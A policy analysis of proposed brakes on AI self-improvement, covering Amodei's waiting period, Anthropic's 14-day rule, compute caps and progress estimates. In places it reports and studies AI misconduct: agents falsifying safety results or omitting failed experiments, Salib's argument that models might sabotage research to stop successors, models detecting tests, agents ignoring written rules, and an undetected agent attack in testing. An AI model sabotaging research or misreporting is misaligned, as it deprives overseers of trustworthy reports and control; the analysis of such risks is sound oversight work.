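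An exemption based on the purpose of the research would be easy to write, but a company could abuse it by moving a project to its safety team without changing the work. A narrower exemption could list tasks that protect or test existing systems, such as monitoring agents, repairing security holes and looking for dangerous behaviour in a finished model. These tasks do little to make the next model more capable. The exemption would not cover new training methods, even those intended for safety. That would delay some useful safety work, as OpenAI warns.

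Another disadvantage of a broad exemption is that it allows a company to use its newest and least understood model on safety research first. Clymer and colleagues warn that misaligned agents might falsify the results of safety experiments, or fail to report harmful behaviour when they judge other models. A faulty model could then do the most damage in the exempt work, so any exemption should come with closer human checks on that work.

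### Four kinds of rule

A ban on development without human control would cost companies almost nothing today and would not slow anyone down yet, because no disclosed system does what it would forbid. Its value is that governments could agree on the limit before a company has a strong commercial reason to cross it. According to BOL News, critics of Bengio's proposal doubt that governments could enforce it, because they would have to monitor AI training and computing around the world. Inside a company, an inspector would face the problem of the Monday manager and would have to show that the people in charge had no real control.

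A rule that people must approve key decisions is easier to check, because an inspector can ask who approved what. In March 2024, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing proposed that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer and colleagues note that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* suggests learning from financial regulation, which has long required firms to name supervisors for the automated systems they use. A named supervisor is responsible for the system but may not understand it.

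Approval would work best for a few large decisions, such as whether to start the main training run or give agents access to more chips. It would work badly for thousands of small experiments, because if the law required a signature for each one, people would soon be signing without reading. Anthropic's staff already read very few of the agent transcripts that its monitoring system flags.

A cap on the computing power available to automated researchers would avoid that problem. The company could let its agents work as they liked within the cap, and an auditor could measure the total computing used. Clymer and colleagues mention compute limits on experiments among the tools for controlling agents. The cap would also have to cover the computing that runs the agents themselves, because AI companies use it for much of their engineering, experiment design and data generation, as Ball points out.

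A cap would still be hard to set and enforce. Sarma and colleagues found that no AI company systematically reports how much computing goes to AI-directed experiments. Without that information, a government would not know where to set the limit. Companies would also have a reason to describe an experiment as human-directed even if a person had typed only the first instruction. And because algorithms keep improving, the cap would have to fall over time to have the same effect.

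A delay before use lets a company give AI as much of the work as it likes, but the company must wait before giving any to its newest model. Anthropic's 14-day rule is an example. Nobody has to judge whether people are really in control or whether an experiment is human-directed, because the same wait applies to code completion and to choosing research directions. The exemption for safety work brings back some of the difficult judgements. A delay also does nothing to prevent strong recursion after it ends, so it would need to be combined with a ban or an approval rule.

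### An early design, and what has happened since

Clymer and colleagues published *Bare Minimum Mitigations* in April 2025, before most of the events behind the current debate. The paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and its authors include researchers at American and Chinese institutions. The group made four recommendations, two for each of two thresholds, and wanted developers to have the safeguards ready by the time AI reached the corresponding threshold. They intended the thresholds for communication, not as legal triggers.

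A company reaches Threshold One when AI agents automate most of its internal research and engineering. The test is whether it would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. In an Anthropic survey of 130 employees, the typical respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with AI as without it, according to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*. If that estimate is right, losing AI would cut output by three-quarters, compared with about half from losing half the staff.

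Anthropic says its productivity figures probably overstate the gain, but any gain above a doubling would meet the test. The company had therefore probably crossed Threshold One by June 2026, when it published the survey. Clymer and colleagues had written that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, but the companies had little more than one year to prepare them.

By this threshold, developers should thoroughly understand how they train and test their models and how they know the models are safe, even if agents do the work. They should inspect training data, check experimental code for signs of sabotage and avoid relying on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it. Anthropic has adopted only part of this. Automated systems review nearly all of the agent transcripts that its monitoring flags. But The Straits Times reports that in October the company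 agreed to an independent assessment by METR, so outsiders now check some of its claims.

Developers should also be able to detect agents that misuse computing power, for example by starting an unauthorised training run, and have a plan to restrict them or shut them down. The Hugging Face incident showed that OpenAI could not do this reliably in July 2026. No agent alerted a researcher, and OpenAI did not notice the attack until one of the targets began tracking it, according to National Law Review. The agents were being tested, not building a new model, but a company that misses an attack on outsiders could also miss a small training run on its own machines.

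AI would cross Threshold Two once it could quickly improve to catastrophic capabilities, for example within a year, with little human help and less than 100 times the computing that frontier developers use for training. Catastrophic capabilities are those that could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Clymer and colleagues propose no specific metric for this threshold and say that AI may never cross it.

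By then, developers should rapidly tell their home governments about catastrophic risks that arise from AI-accelerated research, including those from models they use only internally. Governments still have no regular way to learn about these risks. CSET noted in January 2026 that the first transparency laws for frontier AI do not focus on the automation of AI research. Sarma and colleagues found in October that companies do not systematically report how much of their research AI performs, or how far AI-generated ideas improve their models. Anthropic disclosed in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress. This information is useful, but the filing was meant to inform investors rather than governments.

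The last recommendation is to protect critical software, including the model itself, from thieves, insiders and the AI systems that work with it. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems while it was delaying its next model, according to The Straits Times. Those systems were probably quite vulnerable before, and it is unclear from the figure whether the company could now stop a well-resourced attacker. Sarma and colleagues add that AI research agents already have an insider's access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models. An attacker who took control of one could subtly influence later systems.

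None of the four recommendations limits how much research AI may do or how soon a new model may start, so companies could follow them all and still automate as fast as they liked. In that respect, the recommendations are closer to Ball's safeguards than to a brake. Amodei's waiting period goes further.

### Whether AI systems might hold back on their own

A brake might be less urgent if AI systems had their own reasons to avoid self-improvement. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that they might. The usual argument for AI risk is that people should worry about creating something more capable than they are with different goals, and Salib argues that an AI should worry about this too. The AI doesn't need to feel fear, as long as it acts to protect its goals.

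An AI that tries to give its successor the same goal may still face the problem. Salib gives the example of a system trained to make paper clips. Because it makes them by bending metal, it may come to value the bending itself. If it trains a more capable successor with the same rewards, the successor may discover that casting is more efficient and come to value casting. The successor would make more paper clips, but the older system would see it as a failure and a rival.

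Salib thinks an AI would first become able to recognise this danger, then to improve itself, and only later to align the result. Most people can understand why a misaligned AI is dangerous, few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off once AI reaches roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

In a company, it is mostly people who decide to build the next model, pay for the chips and assign the work. A coding agent can help without having any goal that a successor would threaten. Salib says people might improve AI using systems that have no awareness of their own situation. He calls this a serious danger, but it falls outside his argument. He also accepts that people could push AI beyond human ability themselves. There is no sign in the companies' reports that models are holding back, since the share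 of research that Claude leads at Anthropic rose steeply during 2026.

His argument matters more if the models that do this work develop their own goals. Salib suggests that such models might try to stop people from building better AI by corrupting data, adding bugs or producing false results to mislead researchers. He thinks this could protect humanity. But it would also be the sabotage that Clymer and colleagues warn about, and the company's researchers could no longer trust their own safety experiments.

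## How a waiting period would work

A waiting period would give a developer time to find out whether a new model might sabotage research before the model starts work on its successor. On 30 November 2026, Amodei asked Congress to make such a period compulsory and announced that Anthropic would try a shorter version itself. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), which otherwise mostly quotes his critics, his plan for legislation has more detail and more explicit limits than the plans from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

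### The rule Amodei wants in law

The waiting period is one of five principles Amodei lists for AI legislation, and he calls it a speed limit to prevent full RSI. He accepts that AI will help with development, and according to the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI, he distinguishes this help from full RSI.

The law would apply only to frontier companies. HotAir's hostile opinion piece *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) gives one of the fullest summaries of the rule. Whenever a company had a significantly more capable new frontier model, it would have to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using that model to enhance future frontier models. The rule would probably have narrow exceptions for alignment, security and other safety work.

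A qualified government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Elsewhere in the plan, Amodei gives CAISSI, the AI safety body at the American standards institute NIST, as an example of such an agency.

During the waiting period, the company could sell the new model, unless regulators blocked its release under another part of the plan. It could also train its next model with the help of people and older models, as it could under any brake.

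Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. In a reactor, each atom that splits releases neutrons, which split more atoms. Control rods absorb some of the neutrons, so the reaction continues without speeding out of control. The wait would likewise let AI keep helping to build AI, but limit how quickly one round of development could follow another.

If each model had to wait 90 days before it could help build its successor, a chain of such models could go through at most about four rounds a year. A 60-day wait would allow six rounds and a 14-day wait 26. Nothing the companies have published suggests that they are anywhere near 26 rounds a year, so a 14-day wait would mainly protect against a sudden acceleration.

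### Anthropic's 14 days

Anthropic's own rule covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" (the company's words, quoted by Häggström). For 14 days, the company will not use the model for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. The 14 days begin when training is complete, according to InfoCom's Greek news report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

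| | Proposed law | Anthropic's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60 to 90 days at first | 14 days |
| Models covered | Significantly more capable frontier models | Anthropic models that advance the frontier |
| Off limits | Enhancing future frontier models | Research aimed at making future models more capable |
| Exempt | Safety work, probably within narrow limits | Safety work, after approval for internal use |
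| Who can lengthen it | A qualified agency | Anthropic |
| Who can end it | Congress | Anthropic |

*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment that may grow longer. Anthropic adopted the rule, its first brake, weeks after saying it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. The company could drop the rule without anyone else's approval.

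The 14-day wait is weaker than it looks because it can end before the company approves a model for use by its own staff. Safety work can begin as soon as that approval is given, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. If testing and approval take three weeks, the wait delays nothing. This could easily happen, since The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has already pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model. A wait of 60 or 90 days would be much more likely to outlast the approval process.

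### One model, from the end of training to day 90

Imagine a company whose current model, Model A, writes most of its code. On 1 March it finishes training Model B, which is significantly more capable. Suppose the law sets a 90-day wait and counts it from the end of training, as Anthropic does.

On day 0, the company blocks Model B from its research systems. The thousands of agents working on the next model, Model C, continue to run on Model A.

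By day 10, testers have finished their checks and the company has approved Model B for internal use. Security staff use it to search the company's servers for weaknesses, and alignment researchers have it read Model A's transcripts for signs of deception. The accounts department can use it too, because bookkeeping does not improve future models. But a researcher preparing Model C is not allowed to ask Model B to debug the training code, generate practice tasks or grade Model C's answers.

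On day 14, Anthropic's rule would let her start. Under the law, she has to wait another 76 days.

On day 30, the company releases Model B to customers and begins pretraining Model C. It can do both because people and Model A prepared the training run.

On day 45, the alignment team notices that Model B sometimes leaves failed experiments out of its reports. Without the wait, Model B would by now have spent weeks reporting on experiments for Model C, and researchers might have based decisions on those reports. The company tells the agency, which can lengthen the wait. The law's drafters would have to decide whether the agency could lengthen it for a single model or only for all of them. They would also need to keep the wait from expiring while the agency decides, perhaps with an automatic hold.

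If the agency does nothing, the wait ends on 30 May, day 90. Model C is still in training then, so Model B can design Model C's reinforcement learning tasks and grade its attempts. The wait has only kept Model B out of the decisions about Model C's design and pretraining.

Under this rule, nobody has to show that Model B is safe before it joins the research. The wait would end on day 90 even if the alignment team had barely examined the model. A fixed-term pause has the same weakness. Another part of Amodei's plan would address this by letting regulators block models that pass certain capability thresholds without adequate safeguards.

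### The older model keeps working

The wait delays only what the newest model adds over the one before it. If Model A can already do most of the research, the company loses little by keeping Model B out of that work for three months.

This is a serious limitation, because existing models have already sped up research a great deal and developers could keep using them. METR estimated that AI doing AI research accounts for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, according to Freedom Bunker. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety non-profit CivAI, says that nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today", Common Dreams reports. That seems to be true of the waiting period.

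The wait would matter more if companies produced better models in quick succession. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days later. If a company finished a significantly better model that often, a 90-day wait would usually keep its researchers two models behind the newest one. A 14-day wait would keep them one model behind for 14 of every 48 days.

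A company could also improve Model A in small steps. No single update would count as significantly more capable than the last, yet after ten updates Model A might be as good as Model B. To prevent this, the law could require each update to be compared with the last model that had completed a wait, so that small gains would be counted together.

### When training ends, and which copies count

If the waiting period starts when training ends, a company has some freedom to choose the start date, because training has several stages and often continues after release.

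A developer could declare a model finished after pretraining and use the 90-day waiting period for reinforcement learning. By day 90 the model would be much more capable than when the clock started, and nobody would have had three months to study the new version. Restarting the clock after any large amount of further training would address this. MIRI's draft treaty already limits the number of operations used to further train existing models, and a waiting period could use a similar measure with a different threshold.

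A company could also do the opposite and claim that training has not ended. Developers regularly save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training, and a late checkpoint may be almost as capable as the finished model. Read literally, a rule that covers the days "after training" does not cover a checkpoint from the week before, so the company could use it to work on Model C before the waiting period begins. The ban on use should therefore start as soon as any checkpoint is significantly more capable, but the countdown should start only when training ends.

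Distillation raises a similar problem. A developer trains one model, usually a smaller one, on another's answers so that it picks up some of the other's abilities. A distilled copy of Model B might not meet any official definition of a frontier model and still be a better researcher than Model A. A sensible law would require the same waiting period for the copy as for the original.

But a company can also pass on a model's abilities without copying it. Once Model B is on sale, it produces millions of answers for customers. If the company trains Model C on those answers, Model B has helped build its successor, even though no researcher has used Model B. So the ban would have to cover the model's output as well as the model itself.

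Anthropic's rule also binds only Anthropic. A rival that buys access to the newest Claude on the day of its release can immediately use it to write training code. A law that restricted only each developer's use of its own models would leave a similar gap, because two companies could use each other's models. To close it, the law would have to ban every frontier developer from using a new model for such work until that model's waiting period ended.

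### Deciding what is significantly more capable

Someone has to test quickly whether the waiting period applies to a new model, because the restriction should start on day 0. A company that expects to lose three months has a reason to choose tests on which the new model looks only slightly better. The model's behaviour may also distort the result, since some models can detect when they are being tested.

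Diario TI reports that Amodei welcomed OpenAI's proposal to measure capability by perplexity as a step towards a common standard. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The result is hard to dispute, but it may miss the gains that matter for this rule, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at research without making it better at predicting text. A test for the waiting period should therefore include research tasks.

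A safer rule would make any model from a very large training run wait unless the developer can show that it is no more capable than the last one. The developer would then want to produce good measurements instead of avoiding them. Some harmless models would also have to wait, but safety teams could still use them.

The law must also define which model a new one has to surpass to trigger the wait. If it only has to be better than the company's own previous model, every frontier company waits each time it makes progress, and their relative positions stay roughly the same. If it has to be better than any model in the world, only the leader waits, and a company in second place could match the leader's model and use its own immediately. Freedom Bunker points out that 60 to 90 days is a large share of the leader's advantage, which Amodei says is rarely more than a few months. A leading company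 would probably accept the first definition much more readily. The second would also give companies a reason to hide how good their models are, or to stay just behind the leader.

### What safety teams could do with the model

The exemption for safety work lets a company use its newest model during the waiting period, and some of that work can make future models more capable. The company also decides what counts as safety work. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic draws its own line between capability and safety work.

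Suppose an alignment researcher asks Model B on day 20 why agents lose track of their instructions during long jobs. The answer makes agents both safer and better at such jobs, which speeds up the preparation of Model C. The researcher has not broken a rule against research "aimed at" capabilities, because her aim was safety. A security engineer could do the same by asking Model B to check the training code for vulnerabilities and accepting its suggestions for making the code run faster.

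A law could restrict where research results are used, whatever the researcher intended. Safety teams could study Model B freely, but the company could not use what they learned from it to train Model C until the waiting period ended. Urgent security repairs would need an exception. The rule would delay some useful safety work, including better alignment methods, but only by weeks.

A company can enforce part of a waiting period with software. Tech Trenches describes a coding agent that ignored a written rule in capital letters and published code twice. It concludes that agents can ignore written rules but are bound by checks built into the software. For a waiting period, the company's research system would block the new model from running on any project outside an approved list. Anthropic already has some of the necessary controls, because it keeps its most sensitive models on restricted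 computing clusters to protect them from theft.

Someone would still need to check the approved list, and an embedded evaluator could do that. But the blogger thezvi writes that companies have not given such evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. A company would also want to keep a list of its research projects from outsiders.

### Objections to the rule itself

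Some critics want a ban because they think a delay would only postpone the same outcome. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded to Amodei's essay by calling for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control". He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. Sanders, like Häggström, compares the situation to driving towards a cliff.

Critics are right that the waiting period doesn't itself set a point where development must stop. A company could let Model B design and train Model C with no human involvement, starting on day 91, without breaking this rule. Amodei calls full RSI dangerous and presents the waiting period as a way to prevent it, so relying on a delay without also prohibiting full RSI is a large omission. Yoon calls the proposed waiting periods "too fast" and says that the plan would let the industry get dangerously close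 to full RSI. Häggström, who counts the delay over six more generations of Claude, is also dissatisfied with the 14 days.

Amodei replies that even a limited delay prevents a new model from immediately starting to improve the next generation, The Straits Times reports. He regards the 14-day delay as a small first step, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

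The reply is correct, and the critics underestimate it. The faster the loop becomes, the more a fixed wait slows it. If a company takes six months to build each model, a 90-day wait adds at most half as much again. If AI cut that time to ten days, the same wait would make each round ten times as long. The wait would therefore have the greatest effect in the case that worries people most, a rapid series of models that each build the next, but only if the company could not make the same progress with the older model and the definitions left no way around the wait.

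Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, object to regulating models case by case. According to Common Dreams, they argue that nobody knows how to determine reliably what dangers a model may pose in future, and that companies could continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". This objection is stronger against the parts of Amodei's plan that rely on safety tests than against the wait, which applies to every significantly more capable model whether or not a test finds a danger. It does apply to the agency's power to extend the wait beyond 90 days, because officials who cannot recognise a dangerous model will not know when to use that power.

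Critics from industry fear that power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but never how to restrain the regulators who could shut it down. He also expects large companies with many lawyers to write the rules and keep others out. HotAir argues that the outside auditors in Amodei's plan have close financial and personal ties to Anthropic.

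A fixed wait gives officials less discretion than most safety rules, because the number of days is the same for everyone. But an agency that could extend the wait by any number of days for any reason could turn it into a pause, or use it to punish a company the government disliked. Congress could set a maximum, require published reasons and give companies a right of appeal. A limit on extensions would satisfy Le Pogam more than it would Yoon, who already thinks the waiting periods are too short.

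The claim about protecting incumbents is weaker for this rule than for others. Only companies with the most capable new models have to wait, while a start-up far from the frontier carries on as before. But much depends on how the law defines a frontier company. HotAir quotes a critic who says that Anthropic circulated sample legislation in Congress with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, about a hundredth of what today's frontier models take to train. At that threshold, smaller companies might have to prove that their models were not significantly more capable, and the lawyers and tests would cost them proportionally more.

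Critics also object that the law would bind only American companies. According to Freedom Bunker, one Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index in November. A single index is weak evidence that the two countries are level, and Amodei puts the American lead at up to 6 to 12 months. But a 90-day wait could use up a good part of that lead if the newest models contribute a lot to research. If they contribute little, the wait would reduce the lead only slightly, but it would also do little to slow recursive self-improvement.

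## How much each measure would slow progress

AI progress comes from more computing power, research by people, and research by AI systems. A hard pause limits all three, while a brake on recursive self-improvement limits only research by AI systems. A waiting period, which temporarily keeps a company's newest model out of research, slows the company only by as much as that model would have helped.

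### More compute, human research and AI research

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collected estimates of how fast each source has grown. It found fairly good data on computing but very little on what AI contributes.

| Source of progress | Estimated growth | Under a hard pause | Under a brake on RSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| More compute | Computing per training run: 4 to 5 times a year since 2010 | No larger training runs | Continues |
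| Human research | Staff at frontier companies: 2 to 3 times a year, 2023 to 2025 | Stops where it would improve frontier models | Continues |
| AI research | Share of OpenAI's research computing that runs coding models: 100-fold in six months of 2026 | Stops where it would improve frontier models | Restricted |

Research by people and by AI improves training methods. These improvements are usually estimated to make pretraining three times as efficient each year, and estimates for the whole training process range from 3.5 to 10 times.

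By a rough calculation, even a brake that stopped every improvement in methods, including those people find, would have left more than half of AI progress in place. If training runs grow 4.5-fold a year and better methods make each operation count three times as much, the combined gain is 13.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplied gains into shares of a total, larger runs supply about 58% of that gain and better methods 42%. In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, Davidson, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, similarly guessed that software, meaning everything except more computing, had contributed about half of the previous five years' progress.

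The sources are not fully separate, because researchers need computing to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, and 90% into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model. Davidson considered slow, expensive experiments the strongest objection to his claim that AI researchers could make progress ten times as fast. But he thought AI could partly overcome this by catching bugs before an experiment starts, stopping the experiment once the answer is clear and analysing the results more thoroughly.

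### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI research adds comes from METR's study of Anthropic. A small team worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The team examined data on training, computing and staffing, test results for unreleased models, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR accepts no payment for its work, but that AI companies have given it free access to their models.

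METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. That score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Allowing for other sources of error, METR estimates that the true figure is between 1.3 and 3.

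The estimate depends heavily on which models it includes. Anthropic had reported 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it adds three models that Anthropic finished between July and October but had not released. These models make it hard to argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise not changed, though the blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue this. Lorica reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Part of the doubling may therefore be particular to Anthropic.

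METR also gives reasons why the index could be misleading. It measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI may improve faster on these than on messier work. Progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. But the figure could also be too low for the coming months if companies automate more of the research.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. Employees told METR that they mostly used AI as an assistant, and that fully autonomous work was not yet the main way research advanced.

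Readers cannot check the 80% figure because of Anthropic's redactions. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", ETV Bharat reports. That is a reasonable concern if the aim is to slow the race. However, METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. The redactions also cover the analysis behind METR's statement that it saw no major bottleneck likely to stop further progress in the next 12 months. METR changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study and has little confidence in that conclusion.

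The study is still better evidence than Anthropic's own statements. METR found that Anthropic's public August risk report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the July models had already passed an early-warning threshold.

### Whether more computing explains the acceleration

Some sceptics think progress sped up because Anthropic spent more on chips. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an earlier analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, suggested that the model might have used more compute than Anthropic's usual trend, since leaked information described a new class of larger models. If so, progress could slow again once compute returned to trend. METR saw Anthropic's compute data and rejected faster growth in training compute as the cause, which is a good answer to this version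 of the objection.

Ball points out on Hyperdimensional that companies have also enormously increased the computing power they use to run their agents, and that METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out as a cause.

Ball is right, but his point does not make AI research less important. Agents work by running a model on chips, so "more AI research" and "more computing for agents" largely describe the same thing. This matters for the design of a brake because a waiting period would keep the newest model out of research, but the company could still use its chips to run more copies of an older model.

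METR's estimates give a rough upper limit for how much a brake could slow progress at Anthropic. If progress now runs at twice the earlier rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, removing AI's contribution would reduce progress to about 1.2 times the earlier rate, a slowdown of 40%. This calculation assumes that the contributions add together, which they may not. A slowdown that large would require a complete ban on the AI assistance behind the acceleration, not just a delay for the newest model. A hard pause would bring frontier progress close to zero.

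Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. She works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version. If better methods supplied half of the earlier progress and training compute keeps growing at the old pace, methods have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so labour has to increase by the square of the desired speed-up in methods. To improve methods two to three times as fast, researchers would need to work roughly four to nine times as fast.

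Cotra raises this figure to perhaps tenfold because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her estimate. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally.

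If doubling progress takes ten times the labour, as she argues, then a brake that removes some of that labour would slow progress by much less than the share removed. She does not discuss this implication.

### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

AI can speed up research without starting a process that keeps accelerating. Davidson illustrated the difference with an imaginary AI worker that writes three research papers in three months. The papers make the worker twice as efficient, so the same chips can now run two workers. If doubling efficiency again takes four papers, the two workers finish in two months, and progress accelerates. If it takes eight papers, they need four months, and progress slows even though there are more workers.

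Cunningham and colleagues ask which of these cases describes AI today. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep it going without any growth in human staff, training compute or other outside inputs. This requires that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

**return to research × research gained per index point × index points gained from better methods > 1**

The return to research compares how fast methods improve with how fast research inputs grow. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is estimated at about 1. Data from Epoch AI give about 6.5 for the last number, so a threefold improvement in methods raises a model's score on the Epoch index by about seven points. Those seven points must then roughly triple research effort for the next improvement to come equally fast. The condition is met if each additional point makes research at least 15% more productive.

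They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. At that rate, seven points would less than double research effort. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, in which case the true gain is further below the threshold.

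However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and they think the gain per point is increasing. Their paper also appeared in September, before METR's study. In the polls that METR saw, employees reported twice the productivity gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If the newer model was less than about four and a half points better, a doubling would put the gain per point above the threshold. The polls are too weak to establish this, but they are a reason not to rely on the 9% figure for long.

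A real acceleration could also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of training much more than others, and progress would then stall at the parts it cannot improve. Some improvements also have a natural limit. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, no researcher, human or AI, can make it more than twice as fast.

Whether the acceleration sustains itself affects which measure would work. If it doesn't, AI research needs more chips and staff every year to keep up its pace, so a limit on computing alone would eventually slow it. But self-sustaining research could keep accelerating on the chips a company already has. A limit on training runs would then miss much of the danger, and governments would also need a brake on AI research.

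### What a single wait costs

The cost of a waiting period depends on how much faster research goes with the new model than with the old one. Suppose progress runs at a rate r₀ with the old model and r₁ with the new one. During a wait of W days, the company makes W × r₀ of progress instead of W × r₁. Dividing the difference by r₁ gives the delay, in days of progress at the new rate:

**delay = W × (1 − r₀/r₁)**

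The following figures are an illustration, not a forecast. They compare a new model that makes progress 20% faster with one that doubles it.

| Measure | Delay if the new model makes progress 20% faster | Delay if it doubles progress |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 days | 7 days |
| 60-day wait | 10 days | 30 days |
| 90-day wait | 15 days | 45 days |
| Complete halt for 42 days | 42 days | 42 days |

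A complete halt stops all progress, so a 42-day halt causes a 42-day delay. To cause the same delay, a waiting period would have to last 84 days if the new model doubles the speed of progress, and 252 days if it makes progress 20% faster.

The 20% column is probably closer to the present situation. By METR's estimates, removing AI's whole contribution to the acceleration would only reduce progress from 2 to 1.2 times the earlier rate, which makes r₁/r₀ about 1.7. Losing one new model while keeping the previous one should slow progress less. If the polls are right that the newest model doubles researchers' output, then on Cotra's assumptions, losing it would slow the improvement of methods by about 29% and overall progress by about 22%. A 90-day wait would then delay progress by about 20 days, and a 14-day wait by about three.

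Even these figures may be too high, because a company could make up for using a weaker model by running more copies of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates which imply that one point on the Epoch index has about the same effect as 16% to 35% more computing for running the model. Opus 4.8 is one point better than Opus 4.7, so a company barred from using Opus 4.8 in its research could compensate by running Opus 4.7 on 16% to 35% more chips. The estimates are old and combine two separate studies, and more copies would not help with a problem that the older model cannot solve at all. But for small improvements, a rich company could avoid much of the delay by paying for more chips.

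The formula also counts days when nobody could have used the new model anyway. If testing and approval take up the first three weeks of a 90-day wait, only the remaining 69 days slow progress. The resulting delay is about 12 days if the new model makes progress 20% faster.

A company that produced four significantly better models a year, each bringing a 20% gain and each subject to a 60-day wait, would lose about 40 days of progress a year. That slowdown of roughly 11% is substantial but far from a pause.

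### When each model must help to build the next

The formula gives small delays because the old model keeps working during the wait. A wait slows progress much more if each model must help build its successor, because it then limits the number of generations a year. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four.

Häggström has this kind of chain in mind when he criticises Anthropic's 14-day wait. He assumes that after RSI takes off, six more generations of Claude would pass before Anthropic could no longer stop its AI. He also assumes that no progress happens during the waits and that nothing builds up during them that would speed up progress afterwards. Under these assumptions, six waits of 14 days give people 84 extra days, less than three months.

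His arithmetic is correct, but it gives the maximum delay that six such waits could add. The delay is smaller if people and older models keep making progress. The table uses his six generations for all three waits and assumes, for simplicity, that every new model brings the same gain.

| Length of each wait | New model makes progress 20% faster | New model doubles progress | No progress without the new model |
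|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 14 days | 42 days | 84 days |
| 60 days | 60 days | 180 days | 360 days |
| 90 days | 90 days | 270 days | 540 days |

Häggström's objection to the 14-day wait therefore holds under either calculation. The wait would delay progress by less than three months on his assumptions, and by perhaps two to six weeks on more realistic ones. He adds that six generations may be a gross overestimate of how many remain. If only three remained, every figure in the table would halve.

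The argument is less convincing against the longer wait Amodei wants in law. Six waits of 90 days would add almost 18 months, within the extra year or two he hopes for, if each model had to help build the next. But if each new model made progress only 20% faster, the same six waits would add three months. So the 90-day wait gives Amodei the time he wants only if AI research depends almost entirely on the newest model.

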